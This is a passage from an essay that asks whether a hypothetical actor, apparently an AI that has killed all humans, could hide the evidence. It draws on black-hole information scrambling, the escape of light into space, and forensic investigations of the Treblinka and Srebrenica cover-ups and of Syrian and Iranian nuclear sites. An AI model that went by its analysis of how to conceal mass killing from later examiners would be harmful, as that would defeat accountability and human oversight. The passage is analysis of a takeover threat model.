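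She would do much better with a young black hole. Hayden and Preskill conclude that information that falls in before a black hole has lost half its entropy stays hidden until that point. Losing half takes about 65 per cent of the black hole's lifetime, which is more than 10⁶⁷ years for one with the mass of the Sun. All the black holes astronomers have identified are young in this sense. They are colder than the microwave radiation that fills the sky, so they still take in more energy than they give off.

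Bob also has to decode the radiation, a problem Hayden and Preskill mostly set aside. Their Bob looks up his answer in a codebook with 2ᵏ entries, which would be impossibly large for any real diary. In 2013 Daniel Harlow and Patrick Hayden argued that the decoding would take too long. *Unitary Complexity and the Uhlmann Transformation Problem* (2023) explains that the black hole may have evaporated by the time anyone finishes. Nobody has proved from first principles that the decoding is so hard, but Kim, Tang and Preskill note in *The ghost in the radiation* (2020) that its difficulty follows from assumptions cryptographers already make about codes meant to resist quantum computers. Brakerski showed in *Black-Hole Radiation Decoding is Quantum Cryptography* (2022) that the problem is hard if and only if certain basic tools of quantum cryptography exist.

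*Black Hole Radiation Decoding in the Haar Random Oracle Model* (Cochran and Mantri, 2026) has since proved a limit that needs no such assumption, though it applies to an idealised black hole. The paper treats the mixing as a completely random operation that the examiner can run forwards or backwards. An examiner with all the radiation and everything still inside the black hole can recover a lost qubit with a single backward run. An examiner with only the radiation needs a number of runs that grows in proportion to 2ʰ, where *h* is the number of qubits still in the black hole, as long as those qubits make up no more than a sixteenth of the total. With fewer runs, the examiner can do little better than guess.

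If 1,500 out of 1,600 qubits have come out, for example, the examiner needs about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, runs. At a billion runs a second, that would take about 4 × 10¹³ years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. By the earlier threshold, the examiner had enough evidence once it held somewhat more than half of the qubits, but it still can't use that evidence because 6 per cent of the total is missing.

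The calculation is the same whether the missing qubits are inside a black hole or are photons that escaped through a window during a fire. Sufficiently thorough mixing would therefore protect a burned letter in the same way, unless the chemistry of fire allows a shortcut that a random operation does not. Waiting helps only if the examiner collects everything. Once the black hole has evaporated and the examiner has all of its radiation, *h* is zero and one backward run is enough.

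A black hole also hides only what falls into it. Alice's diary may be out of reach, but anyone who read it beforehand can still repeat its contents.

### Which facts are fully scrambled

All these results assume complete mixing. Aaronson mentions theorems about how long mixing takes in simple models. In the fastest of these models, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of particles, so 10²³ particles would need roughly a hundred steps. Smoke may mix almost this fast. Solids often don't, because their atoms mostly stay in place. Where mixing is incomplete, the examiner may need less computing power.

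Facts also differ in how widely they spread before any mixing begins. *Quantum Darwinism and the quality of Petz recovery* (Torvinen, Keski-Vakkuri and Pranzini, 2026) models an object that affects many separate parts of its surroundings in much the same way, as a lit object affects the photons that bounce off it. The paper then uses a standard mathematical procedure to reconstruct the object's state from larger and larger parts of the surroundings. The accuracy rises at first and then levels off, so adding to a moderate share improves it little. In the table above, by contrast, nearly all the gain comes at the very end.

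Most events go through both stages. An event first leaves many copies of a fact in its surroundings, and each copy then mixes with whatever surrounds it at a different speed. The death of a city's population leaves copies in bones, buildings, sediment and departing light, and an examiner can read the fact from any copy that hasn't yet fully mixed. If only a few computers held the order to kill them, the order is probably as unrecoverable as the text of a burned letter once somebody has wiped the memory chips and the heat from wiping them has spread.

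To find out how much an actor can destroy, researchers would have to measure how completely facts of this kind become mixed into the remains. They could wipe a drive or burn a page whose contents they know, then measure what share of the remains they need to recover one chosen fact and how fast that share grows. If a small sample is still enough after many years, the fact has survived, but if the share soon approaches the whole, the fact is lost to any examiner who misses even a little of the remains. Google Quantum AI and collaborators did something similar on their chip, where they could track one qubit's influence as it spread to the others, round by round, but nobody can yet track a fact that way through 10²³ atoms of ash.

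## Whether copies carried off by light can be caught

An actor can burn a letter or wipe a memory chip because the evidence is still within reach. Light is harder to deal with because it leaves so quickly. Sunlight reflected from an outdoor killing is beyond the orbit of Jupiter an hour later. Ford bases his case on such signals, which he says no civilisation can recall. Whether they threaten the actor depends on how many there are, whether anything can stop them, and how much a distant examiner could learn from them.

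### How surroundings copy a fact

Quantum physics explains why ordinary objects send out so many images of themselves. In the interferometer described earlier, a photon follows a superposition of two paths until something outside the device records which one it takes. The superposition then no longer has any visible effect, a loss physicists call *decoherence*. A photon crossing a dark, empty box can avoid decoherence for a while, but a chair can't, because light and air constantly strike it and bounce off differently depending on where it stands.

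The physicist Wojciech Zurek argues that the same collisions make the world look definite to us, a theory he calls *quantum Darwinism* and reviews in *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022). An object's surroundings can repeatedly copy some facts about it without disturbing them. Position is the main example, because the forces between things depend on how far apart they are. Superpositions don't survive the copying, but the surroundings end up with many copies of the facts that do, so people in a room can each catch different photons from the same chair and agree about where it is.

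Physicists have tested the idea on very small systems. In a 2019 experiment that Zurek describes, the object was a defect in a diamond and its surroundings were four nearby carbon nuclei. The first part of the surroundings the team measured gave the most information about the defect, and each further part added less, much as in the model by Torvinen and colleagues described earlier.

### How fast light makes copies

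Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculated the rate for a small sphere that could be in either of two places, lit from one side by a distant hot body such as the Sun. After a time *t*, the number of copies of its position in the scattered light is about

*R* ≈ (*t* / *τ*) / ln[1 / (2*δ* ln 2)].

Here *τ* is the decoherence time, roughly how long the light takes to destroy the superposition of the two places, and *δ* is the share of the information that an observer is willing to do without. The logarithm is about 2 if observers accept a 10 per cent shortfall and about 4.3 if they accept only 1 per cent, so being ten times as strict reduces the number of copies by only about half. The number of copies grows in proportion to the time the object spends in the light.

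Riedel and Zurek report that sunlight copies the position of a dust grain one micrometre across about 10⁸ times in a microsecond. That figure looks too high. Their formula holds for objects much smaller than the wavelength of the light, and the grain is about twice the wavelength of green light. Only about 5,000 solar photons hit such a grain in a microsecond, and a photon can hardly carry more than one full copy. But even 5,000 copies per microsecond is five billion per second.

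The copying fails completely in one case, Bennett's evenly heated kiln. Scattering records where an object is by changing the directions in which photons travel. If light already arrives equally from every side, those directions are completely random beforehand, so the change doesn't show. Riedel and Zurek found that such light still destroys superpositions but leaves no copies. Something similar happens in a whiteout, when snow and cloud are equally bright and people walk into drifts they can't see.

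Light that is only partly even helps an actor much less. Riedel and Zurek (2011) later extended the calculation, in *Redundant Information from Thermal Illumination*, to sources that cover any part of the sky. Wider sources make copies less efficiently, but copying stops only if light comes evenly from every direction. Such light would also make it hard for the actor to see what it was doing.

Air molecules also carry off copies, and they usually destroy superpositions more quickly than light does. But the molecules then collide with each other, which scrambles the information they carry. Photons scatter from objects but hardly ever from one another. *The Objective past of a quantum universe* (Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak, 2016) gives this as the reason we learn about the world mostly by looking at it. In empty space, light can keep a readable record for as long as it travels.

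### Records of things that have changed

Quantum Darwinism in its usual form deals with what the surroundings reveal about an object *now*. An examiner wants to know what happened *then*, and Strasberg rebuilt the theory around that question. His condition for a well-recorded past event is

*I*(*X* : *R*) ≈ *H*(*X*).

*H*(*X*) is the number of bits needed to say which of several possible events *X* took place, and *I*(*X* : *R*) is the number of those bits that someone can learn today by measuring a small part *R* of the surroundings. The event is redundantly recorded if *I*(*X* : *R*) nearly equals *H*(*X*) for many separate small parts.

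Strasberg uses a simulation based on a real laboratory set-up to show how a record can keep information about a system's past after it stops revealing the system's present state. A metal cavity starts with either no microwave photons or two. Atoms fly through it one at a time, and each picks up some information about the number of photons without changing it. Meanwhile the photons leak away. By the time 4,000 atoms have passed, the cavity is almost certainly empty whichever way it began, so the early atoms no longer reveal anything about what it contains now. But each group of eight early atoms that Strasberg examined still reveals a good deal about what the cavity held at the start, and this information lasts as long as nothing disturbs the atoms.

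The same holds for light from a city that no longer exists. An actor that clears away the ruins changes what later light will show but does not alter light that has already left.

Strasberg applies his warning about unreadable copies to the enormous numbers that physicists calculate for scattered light. The calculations assume an object smaller than a virus, and they count information in the *phase* of the light, the point each wave has reached in its cycle. The phase shifts are too slight to detect in practice. But anything much bigger than the wavelength of light also shows its position through brightness and colour, which eyes and cameras can pick up. For people and buildings, therefore, the main difficulty in reading what happened to them is distance rather than phase.

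### Chasing the light

Suppose the actor decides an hour after the killing to get the light back. Nothing travels faster than light, so even a pursuing signal would always stay one light-hour behind. A ship travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would fall another three and a half light-days behind every year. The light also leaves in every direction, and after an hour it is spread over a sphere with nearly 30 billion times the surface area of the Earth.

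Zurek argues that the equations describing how light copies an object's position can in principle run in reverse, but only if somebody gathers up every copy. He concludes that once a single copy has escaped into space with no prospect of turning back, the reversal is impossible in principle. Lewis reached a similar conclusion about destroying every trace, but he assumed deterministic laws, while Zurek relies on the speed of light.

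Bennett suggests that a fast enough pursuer might gain on the light, because the thin gas between the stars slows it very slightly. With about 0.03 free electrons per cubic centimetre, a typical density in our part of the galaxy, infrared light with a wavelength of ten micrometres would fall less than a millisecond behind light in a vacuum over ten billion years. Making up an hour's head start would take nearly 10¹⁷ years. Bennett thinks the accelerating expansion of the universe probably rules out the chase anyway, because distant regions move out of reach long before then.

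### Shields built beforehand

An actor that plans ahead can do much better. A roof already in place before an event blocks nearly all the visible light from that event, and it requires no advanced technology.

Even if the actor has already built a shield, it can't catch the light by ordering the shield closed after the killing. If a ring of huge shutters stood one light-hour from Earth, a command to close sent an hour after the killing would reach them an hour after the light had passed through. The actor must send the command by the time of the killing, so it has to know beforehand that it will want to hide something. It can't cover up an accident or an act it only later comes to regret.

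Hiding a whole planet would be a much larger job. A film around the Earth weighing one gram per square metre would weigh more than 500 million tonnes, and it would have to let heat out. Bennett points out that reflecting enough heat back to Earth to recover any particular fact would badly overheat the planet. A shell that let sunlight in and kept all the heat in would also overheat it. If the air alone absorbed the trapped energy, it would warm by about 2 °C a day.

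The actor could instead let the shell absorb the light from inside and give off heat on the outside. The heat would still depend on what had happened inside, but in the scrambled form discussed in the last section, where an examiner needs nearly all of it to recover one fact. From far away, the Earth would look like a plain warm ball. This would hide the act, but an examiner could still detect and date the cover-up, because light that left before the shell closed would show an ordinary planet with cities on it.

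Neutrinos would still escape a shell built to catch light, because they pass through ordinary matter so easily that no practical shield can stop them. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) mentions that they may let us detect events from the universe's first 380,000 years, when it was opaque to light. Nuclear reactors and explosions produce neutrinos, so a shell would not completely hide a nuclear war. But neutrinos pass through detectors just as easily, and they carry no picture of what happened to anyone.

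The actor's messages could also go unrecognised. Lachmann, Newman and Moore proved in *The Physical Limits of Communication* that a message which packs as much information as possible into a given amount of radio or light energy looks exactly like the glow of a warm object to anyone who doesn't know the code, because any regular pattern that would reveal it would also waste capacity. Ordinary broadcasts are full of such patterns, but orders passing between an efficient AI's computers might not be. If the sender encodes information in the light's timing, energy and polarisation but not its direction, however, the best code produces a different spectrum from that of a real warm object, and an examiner could easily tell them apart.

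### Who meets the light

As Bennett argued, examiners on Earth can't recover the departed light either. They have to rely on traces that stayed behind or on an observer farther out.

Examiners who come from far away are in a better position. An event's *future light cone* is all the places and times that a signal from it can reach without moving faster than light. A distant civilisation is outside this region when the killing happens. To visit Earth afterwards, it must enter the region, which means passing through the expanding shell of light exactly once. A ship flying towards Earth at 90 per cent of the speed of light would see an hour-long event in about 14 minutes by its own clock.

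A civilisation can catch the light from an event only as it passes, so a good telescope built a year too late will miss it. Geologists, by contrast, could return to the Cretaceous clay with better instruments. Civilisations farther away can still catch the light and have had longer to prepare, but it is fainter when it reaches them.

The expansion of the universe limits who can ever receive this light. According to Ord, light leaving the Earth now will never reach galaxies that are currently more than 16.5 billion light-years away, so it can reach less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can see. Pössel (2019), in *Cosmic event horizons and the light-speed limit for relative radial motion*, explains that galaxies beyond such a limit recede, in a suitable sense, at least as fast as light, so the light never catches up. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), the limit exists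 only if the expansion keeps accelerating.

This hardly helps an actor. Our own group of galaxies stays together, so expansion never protects the actor from examiners inside it. More distant galaxies move out of reach very slowly. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion each year, so an actor that waited a million years before acting would reduce the number of galaxies its light could reach by only 0.02 per cent. Our group will not be fully isolated for about 150 billion years. Expansion does stretch the light to longer wavelengths and thin it out, and Ord thinks that today's television broadcasts may be undetectable in practice by the time they approach the limit.

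### Reading one square metre from ten light-years away

We can estimate how much a nearby examiner could see by considering one square metre of sunlit ground watched from ten light-years away, which is close by the standards of the galaxy.

In full sunlight, about 1.2 × 10²¹ photons of visible light hit the square metre every second. Suppose it reflects 30 per cent of them evenly over the half of the sky above it, and ignore losses on the way. Ten light-years is 9.5 × 10¹⁶ metres, so each square metre of the examiner's telescope receives

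(1.2 × 10²¹ × 0.3) / [2π × (9.5 × 10¹⁶)²] ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ photons per second.

That is one photon every five million years.

The examiner also has to tell the square metre from the ground next to it. Light waves spread as they pass through any opening, so a telescope needs a certain width to separate two points. To resolve a detail of size *s* at a distance *d* in light of wavelength *λ*, the width has to be roughly

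*D* ≈ *λd* / *s* = (5.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 9.5 × 10¹⁶) / 1 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁰ metres.

This is about a third of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The examiner could combine the light from many smaller mirrors spread over that width instead of filling it with glass. But to collect 100 photons from the square metre in one second, the mirrors would need a total area about 30 times the surface of the Earth.

No law of physics forbids such a telescope, so the obstacle is resources. Despite its size, it would show little detail, since a person is only a dot at a resolution of one metre. The examiner might count people in a field and see that one day they were gone, but it couldn't see their faces or tell whether they were content.

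Large-scale events are much easier to observe. A patch of ground one kilometre across sends out a million times as many photons as a patch one metre across, and the telescope needs only a thousandth of the width, about four times the diameter of the Earth. Such a telescope could show a city burning or farmland turning back into forest. The examiner therefore seems likely to learn from this light whether humanity disappeared, but unlikely to learn how the actor treated individual people.

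Human astronomers are far from doing either. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* (2025) finds that no method now under discussion could produce even a ten-by-ten-pixel map of a planet like ours about 33 light-years away within a human lifetime. Each pixel would be about 1,300 kilometres wide. *The far future of exoplanet direct characterization* (2009) predicts that seeing living organisms on even the nearest such planet will take many centuries, but offers no guess about what physics will be like in a thousand years. An actor has to make that guess, and also has to consider civilisations that may already have been building telescopes for millions of years.

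### Light that comes back

Light that has passed an observer can sometimes return. In early November 1572 a supernova, or exploding star, appeared in the constellation Cassiopeia and soon rivalled Venus in brightness. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded its brightness over the following months. According to *The Optical Evolution of the Tycho Supernova Remnant over Three Decades* (2025), the astronomer Walter Baade used those observations in 1945 to work out how the light had risen and faded, and concluded that the supernova was almost surely Type I. But nobody in 1572 could split the light into a spectrum, and later astronomers kept arguing about the exact type.

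Some of the supernova's light had set off in other directions and struck clouds of dust, which scattered a little of it towards the Earth. This light arrived centuries late because of the detour. Astronomers call this a *light echo*. On 24 September 2008, Krause, Tanaka and colleagues took the spectrum of one such echo in a four-hour exposure with the 8.2-metre Subaru telescope in Hawaii (*Tycho Brahe's 1572 supernova as a standard type Ia explosion*, 2008). The glowing patch had moved 1.4 arcseconds across the sky in the previous 22 days, as an echo should when a flash sweeps through a cloud.

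Astronomers can locate the dust from the time its scattered light arrives. All the points from which scattered light would reach Earth at the same moment lie on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with Earth at one focus and the supernova at the other. Krause and colleagues calculated that the dust was about 460 light-years from the explosion.

The spectrum settled the argument because it had a deep absorption line from silicon, which marks a Type Ia supernova, the explosion of a white dwarf star, and it closely matched four ordinary modern examples. It also showed that calcium had been moving outwards at more than 20,000 kilometres per second, which suggests that the explosion was lopsided. No historical record could have preserved this detail. *Grisms Developed for FOCAS* (2011) describes how astronomers used the same technique to identify the type of another supernova, from about 1680.

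The echo also lost some information. The cloud was at least 90 light-days thick, so light from different stages of the explosion arrived mixed together, and the spectrum is an average over about three months. *SpectAcLE* (2023) presents a better way of estimating how much each stage contributed, with Tycho's supernova as its example. Light scattered by dust also doesn't form an image of the source, because each part of the cloud receives light from the whole source and scatters it in many directions. This preserves the colours and roughly the timing but not the shape.

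An echo of events on Earth would be far harder to use. At its peak, the supernova was about three billion times as bright as the Sun, while the Earth reflects less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Any dust that returned the Earth's light would also return the Sun's. A mirror would work better. Bennett says that people could arrange in advance for views of the Earth or old television broadcasts to come back, and that such signals might also return by accident. He calls them "extraterrestrial fossils".

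Observers can also check several echoes against one another. Krause and colleagues suggest taking spectra from clouds on different sides of the 1572 supernova, since each cloud received light from a different side of the explosion. To spoil such a comparison, an actor would have to reach the clouds before the light did, and so would have to set out before the event.

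## What investigators found after deliberate cover-ups

An examiner who arrives after the light from an event has left has to search the scene itself. Armies and governments have deliberately cleared such scenes several times, and investigators later examined what remained.

### Treblinka

By the summer of 1942, reports of Nazi mass murder were reaching Western countries. *Aktion 1005*, an account by Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, describes the secret Nazi campaign of that name to destroy the evidence. From June 1942 until late 1944, the Nazis forced prisoners, most of them Jewish, to dig up mass graves and burn the bodies.

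The Nazis also tried to erase whole camps, including Treblinka, an extermination camp about 100 kilometres north-east of Warsaw. The archaeologist Caroline Sturdy Colls writes in *The Heart of Terror* that they murdered between 900,000 and a million people there in little more than a year, though other estimates are nearer 800,000. After a prisoners' revolt in August 1943, the Nazis demolished the buildings and levelled the ground. They built a farmhouse with bricks from the gas chambers and posted a guard in it, so that passers-by would think the place had only ever been a farm. An aerial photograph from late 1943, in the BBC's *Treblinka*, shows the site empty except for the farmhouse.

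For decades the Nazi cover-up at Treblinka seemed to have worked. Polish investigators recorded human remains and pieces of buildings there soon after the war, but they stopped after a few days because autumn rain was coming, and hardly anyone remembered their findings. People came to believe that the Nazis had destroyed everything, and Holocaust deniers used the apparent lack of evidence to argue that Treblinka had been only a transit camp. A large memorial, built between 1959 and 1961, reinforced the mistaken belief that nothing remained, because guides told visitors that its obelisk stood where the gas chambers had been, and its builders had found no ruins there.

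Sturdy Colls doubted that anyone could so easily erase a crime on this scale, and in 2010 she began to survey the site. Jewish law forbids disturbing human remains in a grave, so her team had to find the graves without digging. They compared plans drawn by survivors with aerial photographs from 1944 and worked out that the gas chambers could not have been under the obelisk. An aircraft then scanned 3.75 square kilometres with lidar, which measures the shape of the ground by timing reflected laser pulses. Scientific American's *Unearthing the Atrocities of Nazi Death Camps* explains that lidar lets archaeologists remove vegetation from the image and see the bare surface.

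The largest hollow in the southern part of the extermination area lay where the documents suggested the first gas chambers might have stood. Fragments of brick stuck out of the soil, and witnesses had said the gas chambers were the only brick buildings in that part of the camp. Ground-penetrating radar, which sends radio pulses into the earth and records their reflections, showed a roughly rectangular mass about 22 metres by 15, between 0.4 and 2 metres down. It looked like a partly demolished building surrounded by rubble. The team dug small test pits and uncovered remnants of the gas chambers about seventy years after the Nazis had pulled them down.

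Sturdy Colls knew what the rubble was because a few prisoners had lived to describe the building, which radar alone could not have identified. About 200 prisoners escaped during the revolt, and fewer than half of them survived the war. Without their testimony, archaeologists would still have found pits of human remains next to a demolished building, but would have had much more trouble working out how the killers had used it.

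At Sobibór, another of the camps, archaeologists found 22 graves. Most contained burned remains, but four unexpectedly held ten skeletons. *Genetic and phylogeographic evidence for Jewish Holocaust victims* reports gunshot wounds in four of the skulls, as well as pistol cartridges from a Berlin manufacturer, of a type that fit the guards' standard weapons.

Aktion 1005 failed to hide the mass murder, but it destroyed a lot of information about individual victims. Many families still don't know what happened to their relatives, according to DW's *Operation 1005* (2024). This fits Turner's view that small facts are easier to lose than large ones.

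### Srebrenica

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia that the United Nations had declared a safe area. They executed thousands of Muslim men and boys and buried them in mass graves. In September and early October, they dug up many of the graves with heavy machinery and reburied the bodies in more remote places.

The ICTY, the UN tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, began to exhume the graves in 1996. Of the first 21 it opened, 14 were original, or primary, graves, and eight of those had already been disturbed. The other seven were secondary graves, to which the killers had moved bodies. The machines they used tore many bodies apart and mixed the parts, which made it harder to count and identify the dead. But the machines also moved soil, bullets and rubbish from the first grave to the second, so investigators could match the two.

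The geographer Tony Brown used pollen to help link the graves, taking soil from inside skeletons as well as from the ground around them. Wood (2004) reports in *Pollen helps war crime forensics* that one primary grave lay in a wheat field, and that Brown found distinctive wheat pollen with bodies in secondary graves elsewhere. Soil minerals gave a second way to compare sites, and separate work on bullets and cartridges agreed with the pollen and soil evidence in every case.

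A witness told the ICTY that investigators had also matched graves by the wire and cloth used to tie and blindfold the victims, and by large amounts of broken glass. One secondary grave contained thousands of pieces of green glass, according to Eurasia Review's *Forensic Challenge*. The same article describes mechanical watches that had stopped in a pattern rather than at random. A self-winding watch runs down within a day or two of its wearer's last movement, so such a pattern can help date the deaths.

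Debris also linked graves to the place of execution. Janc's *Update to the Summary of Forensic Evidence* (2013) lists broken masonry and door frames in graves at Glogova that investigators could not distinguish from those at a warehouse in Kravica, where soldiers had shot prisoners. A nearby grave at Ravnice contained a piece of painted foam identical to the lettering above one of the warehouse doors. In 1996, investigators found two men's identity papers in the warehouse, and they later identified both men's bodies at Ravnice.

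The reburials even helped investigators find a primary grave. While working on a secondary grave, Cancari Road 3, in 1998, the archaeologist Richard Wright suspected that its bodies had come from near the town of Kozluk. He told the ICTY that when he went there, he found the area covered with soil, apart from one spot with some human remains, clothing and rifle cartridges. Excavation the next year confirmed a massacre. *I have two bones of my son* puts the number of victims at Kozluk at more than 860 and dates the robbing of the graves to September 1995.

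DNA later made the links far more precise, because finding bones from the same person in different graves shows that somebody moved part of the body. By June 2013, Janc could list 1,001 such connections between sites.

The International Commission on Missing Persons (ICMP) identifies victims by comparing DNA from bones with blood samples from relatives. It requires at least 99.95 per cent certainty for a match. ICMP's *Srebrenica Figures as of 30 June 2026* (2026) gives these totals:

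| | Number |
|---|---|
| People missing after the fall of Srebrenica and nearby Žepa | about 8,000 |
| Victims identified | 7,023 |
| Victims identified by DNA | 6,989 |
| Mass graves | 95 |
| Other places where remains lay on the surface | 349 |
| DNA reports that reunited separated remains | 10,788 |

Investigators have identified about 88 per cent of the missing in 31 years, but the killers' cover-up made the work very slow. Federalna's *Selimović* (2026) reports that one victim's remains came from five different graves. Even expert searches missed remains. Wright examined a pit on Hodžići Road in 1998 and thought it was an unused grave, but a Bosnian team found the remains of 90 people there in 2006. The tribunal's team exhumed Branjevo farm in 1996, and a second excavation in 2013 found more remains there.

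About 900 victims are still missing. Sadik Selimović, an investigator at Bosnia's Missing Persons Institute, told the broadcaster Federalna that good information and willing witnesses have run out. In the first half of 2026, his institute checked seven suspected mass grave sites without success.

### Uranium dust and reactor graphite

Processing uranium releases fine dust that settles on walls, clothes and soil. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states have declared their nuclear material, wipe surfaces with cotton cloths or collect soil. Laboratories then search the samples for single particles.

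A grain of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. In natural uranium, roughly 90 million of these are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. (Isotopes are forms of an element that differ in weight.) That many atoms is enough for a laboratory to measure the proportion of uranium-235 and tell natural uranium from enriched. One gram of oxide could make about 175 billion such grains, so a clean-up that removed 99.9999 per cent of them would still leave 175,000. Inspectors would still have difficulty finding one of these in tonnes of soil.

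In September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria cleared away the ruins within weeks and built something else there. Samples that IAEA inspectors took in June 2008 contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium, although Syria had declared no such material at the site. Syria suggested that the particles came from Israeli missiles. The agency thought this unlikely because of the particles' composition and shape, and in 2011 it concluded that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor.

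The particles alone could not have established that, since natural uranium has several uses. The agency also relied on the building's size and layout, satellite images and records of what Syria had bought. In 2024, 17 years after the bombing, it took samples at three other places with suspected links to the reactor. It reported in September 2025 that the samples from one of them contained many processed uranium particles, some of which were consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate into oxide.

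Iran demolished the buildings at Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran, and removed soil before inspectors arrived in 2004. The inspectors' samples contained no nuclear material, but the IAEA warned at the time that the demolition would make any such material very hard to detect. In May 2025, the IAEA concluded from other evidence, including documents, that Iran had used undeclared uranium at the site in 2003.

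A reactor that is still standing can reveal much more, including roughly how much plutonium it has made. Some reactors contain large blocks of graphite, which slow down the neutrons that split uranium. Neutrons also change the impurities in the graphite. Boron, for example, has two natural isotopes, boron-10 and boron-11, and boron-10 readily absorbs neutrons while boron-11 hardly does. The ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 therefore falls as the reactor runs:

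*r* = *r*₀ × e^(−*σΦ*).

Here *r*₀ is the ratio in fresh graphite, about 0.25. *Φ* is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre, and *σ* measures how readily boron-10 absorbs them, about 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ square centimetres. After 10²⁰ neutrons per square centimetre, the ratio has fallen by about a third. After 10²¹, it has fallen by 98 per cent and little boron-10 is left to measure. So for longer exposures, analysts use impurities that change more slowly, such as titanium.

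The same flow of neutrons turns uranium in the fuel into plutonium. Analysts measure graphite from many parts of the reactor and use a computer model of the core to calculate how much plutonium it has produced. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, which developed the method, estimates the error at a few per cent under good conditions. Falsified logbooks would not affect the measurement. But a 3 per cent error on a tonne of plutonium is 30 kilograms, nearly four times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. A state could hide enough plutonium for a few bombs within that error, but not a whole secret programme.

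### After millions of years

All these investigators worked within a human lifetime or so of the events. In 2018 the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank asked whether geologists could detect an industrial civilisation that had existed on Earth millions of years ago, though they did not believe there had been one. Their paper, *The Silurian Hypothesis*, is named after a race of intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*.

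Schmidt and Frank concluded that buildings, tools and other direct evidence older than about four million years would probably never turn up. Cities cover less than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface, and very little of today's surface is more than a few million years old. Almost all of the ocean floor is younger than about 170 million years, because older floor has sunk back into the mantle.

Fossils are just as rare. Strasberg cites an estimate that palaeontologists have recovered between one *Tyrannosaurus rex* in 16,000 and one in 80 million. The higher rate applies only where the fossils are most common. If the same rates applied to the eight billion people alive today, future diggers would find between 100 and 500,000 of them. The roughly 8,000 victims of Srebrenica would leave no more than half a skeleton on average. These rates may not apply to people in mass graves, and they depend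 on how hard people have searched. They still suggest that an atrocity against a town can disappear completely over geological time, while the death of a whole species would leave some bodies to find.

Schmidt and Frank looked for chemical changes in sediment all over the world. Burning coal and oil releases carbon that is low in the isotope carbon-13, so the proportion of carbon-13 in new rock falls. Industry also spreads metals, fertiliser and plastic, and a warming climate changes which species live where. But natural events can produce many of the same changes. About 56 million years ago, a huge release of carbon warmed the Earth by roughly 5 to 7 °C and left a carbon signal much like the one we are leaving now.

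That natural release probably took thousands of years and ours is taking centuries, but old rock may not show the difference. Deep-sea mud often builds up at about one centimetre per thousand years, so only three millimetres would settle during three centuries of industry, and burrowing animals would mix that with older mud. Schmidt and Frank therefore suggested searching for substances that seldom or never form naturally, such as synthetic chemicals or plutonium-244. Half of any plutonium-244 remains after about 81 million years, so 57 per cent of what a civilisation made when the dinosaurs died out would remain today. Exploding stars also make a little, which geologists would have to allow for.

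They also pointed out that a civilisation must become less wasteful to last, so it leaves a fainter signal each year. An efficient AI might never produce a layer as conspicuous as ours. Even from a layer like ours, an examiner could date the end of human industry without learning whether people had died, left or changed their way of life.

### The cover-ups nobody has found

Kathryne Bomberger, ICMP's director-general, says in its *Thirty-One Years After the Srebrenica Genocide* (2026) that science, independent institutions and the rule of law can overcome even the most systematic attempts to conceal mass crimes. They did so at Srebrenica, but we can't infer from the known cases how often such attempts fail. If powerful organisations had carried out 100 cover-ups and 90 had worked perfectly, historians would know of only the other ten, and every cover-up they studied would have failed.

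Studying a known case avoids part of this problem if someone can count what the concealers hid without first finding it. At Srebrenica, families reported who was missing, so researchers know that about an eighth of the victims are still unidentified, including those whose remains the killers successfully hid. According to Federalna's report on this year's reburials (2026), some secondary graves are still undiscovered, as are some "tertiary" graves, to which the killers moved bodies again. At Lavisan-Shian, documents likewise revealed an activity that the soil samples had missed.

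Even so, the figure from Srebrenica applies only to a rushed operation in a small country at war. The killers had weeks, and they dug with ordinary machines. Foreign governments were watching them from the air and listening to their radio traffic. The ICTY quotes an intercepted conversation from 13 July 1995 in which Bosnian Serb soldiers discussed about 6,000 prisoners. The Nazis had more time and far more labour, but they were losing a war and had to abandon the sites to their enemies. Syria cleared Dair Alzour while other states were photographing it from space. None of the three could stop survivors and rivals from collecting evidence.

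### An actor with centuries and sole control

An actor that controlled a site for centuries would have none of these problems, and much of the evidence described above would never reach an examiner. The missing evidence would include the survivors' plans of Treblinka, probably the aerial photographs of it, and the blood samples from relatives of the Srebrenica victims. A laboratory could still show that two bones came from one man, and perhaps where his ancestors had lived, but it couldn't identify him. There would also be no list of the missing, so nobody would know how many bodies to look for.

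The links between graves are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a witness. Wheat pollen in a skeleton shows that the body once lay near wheat. But investigators could use such links only because they had found both graves, often with help from people who knew the area. Someone with centuries to hide the traces could also return to the scene whenever better instruments appeared, though each return would disturb it again. The killers at Srebrenica created much of the evidence against them by going back once.

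Physical changes inside a material are harder to reverse than changes in its position. Cleaning up a reactor site, for example, does not restore the original boron ratio in the reactor's graphite. However, the graphite is evidence only while it exists and examiners can reach it, so an actor that owned the reactor for long enough could destroy the graphite or deny access to it instead of reversing the changes.

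Traces that have spread beyond the site are the hardest to cover up. Nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s left plutonium in lake mud and polar ice across the world, and no government could remove it by clearing a test range. An AI that had killed all humans would presumably control every continent, but it would still have to treat the mud of whole oceans, and the treatment would itself leave a layer. Objects on the Moon would also be hard to erase, because the Moon has no rain or moving plates to destroy them. These traces would probably show that a global civilisation had ended suddenly, but not who had ordered it.

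### When a clean site is evidence

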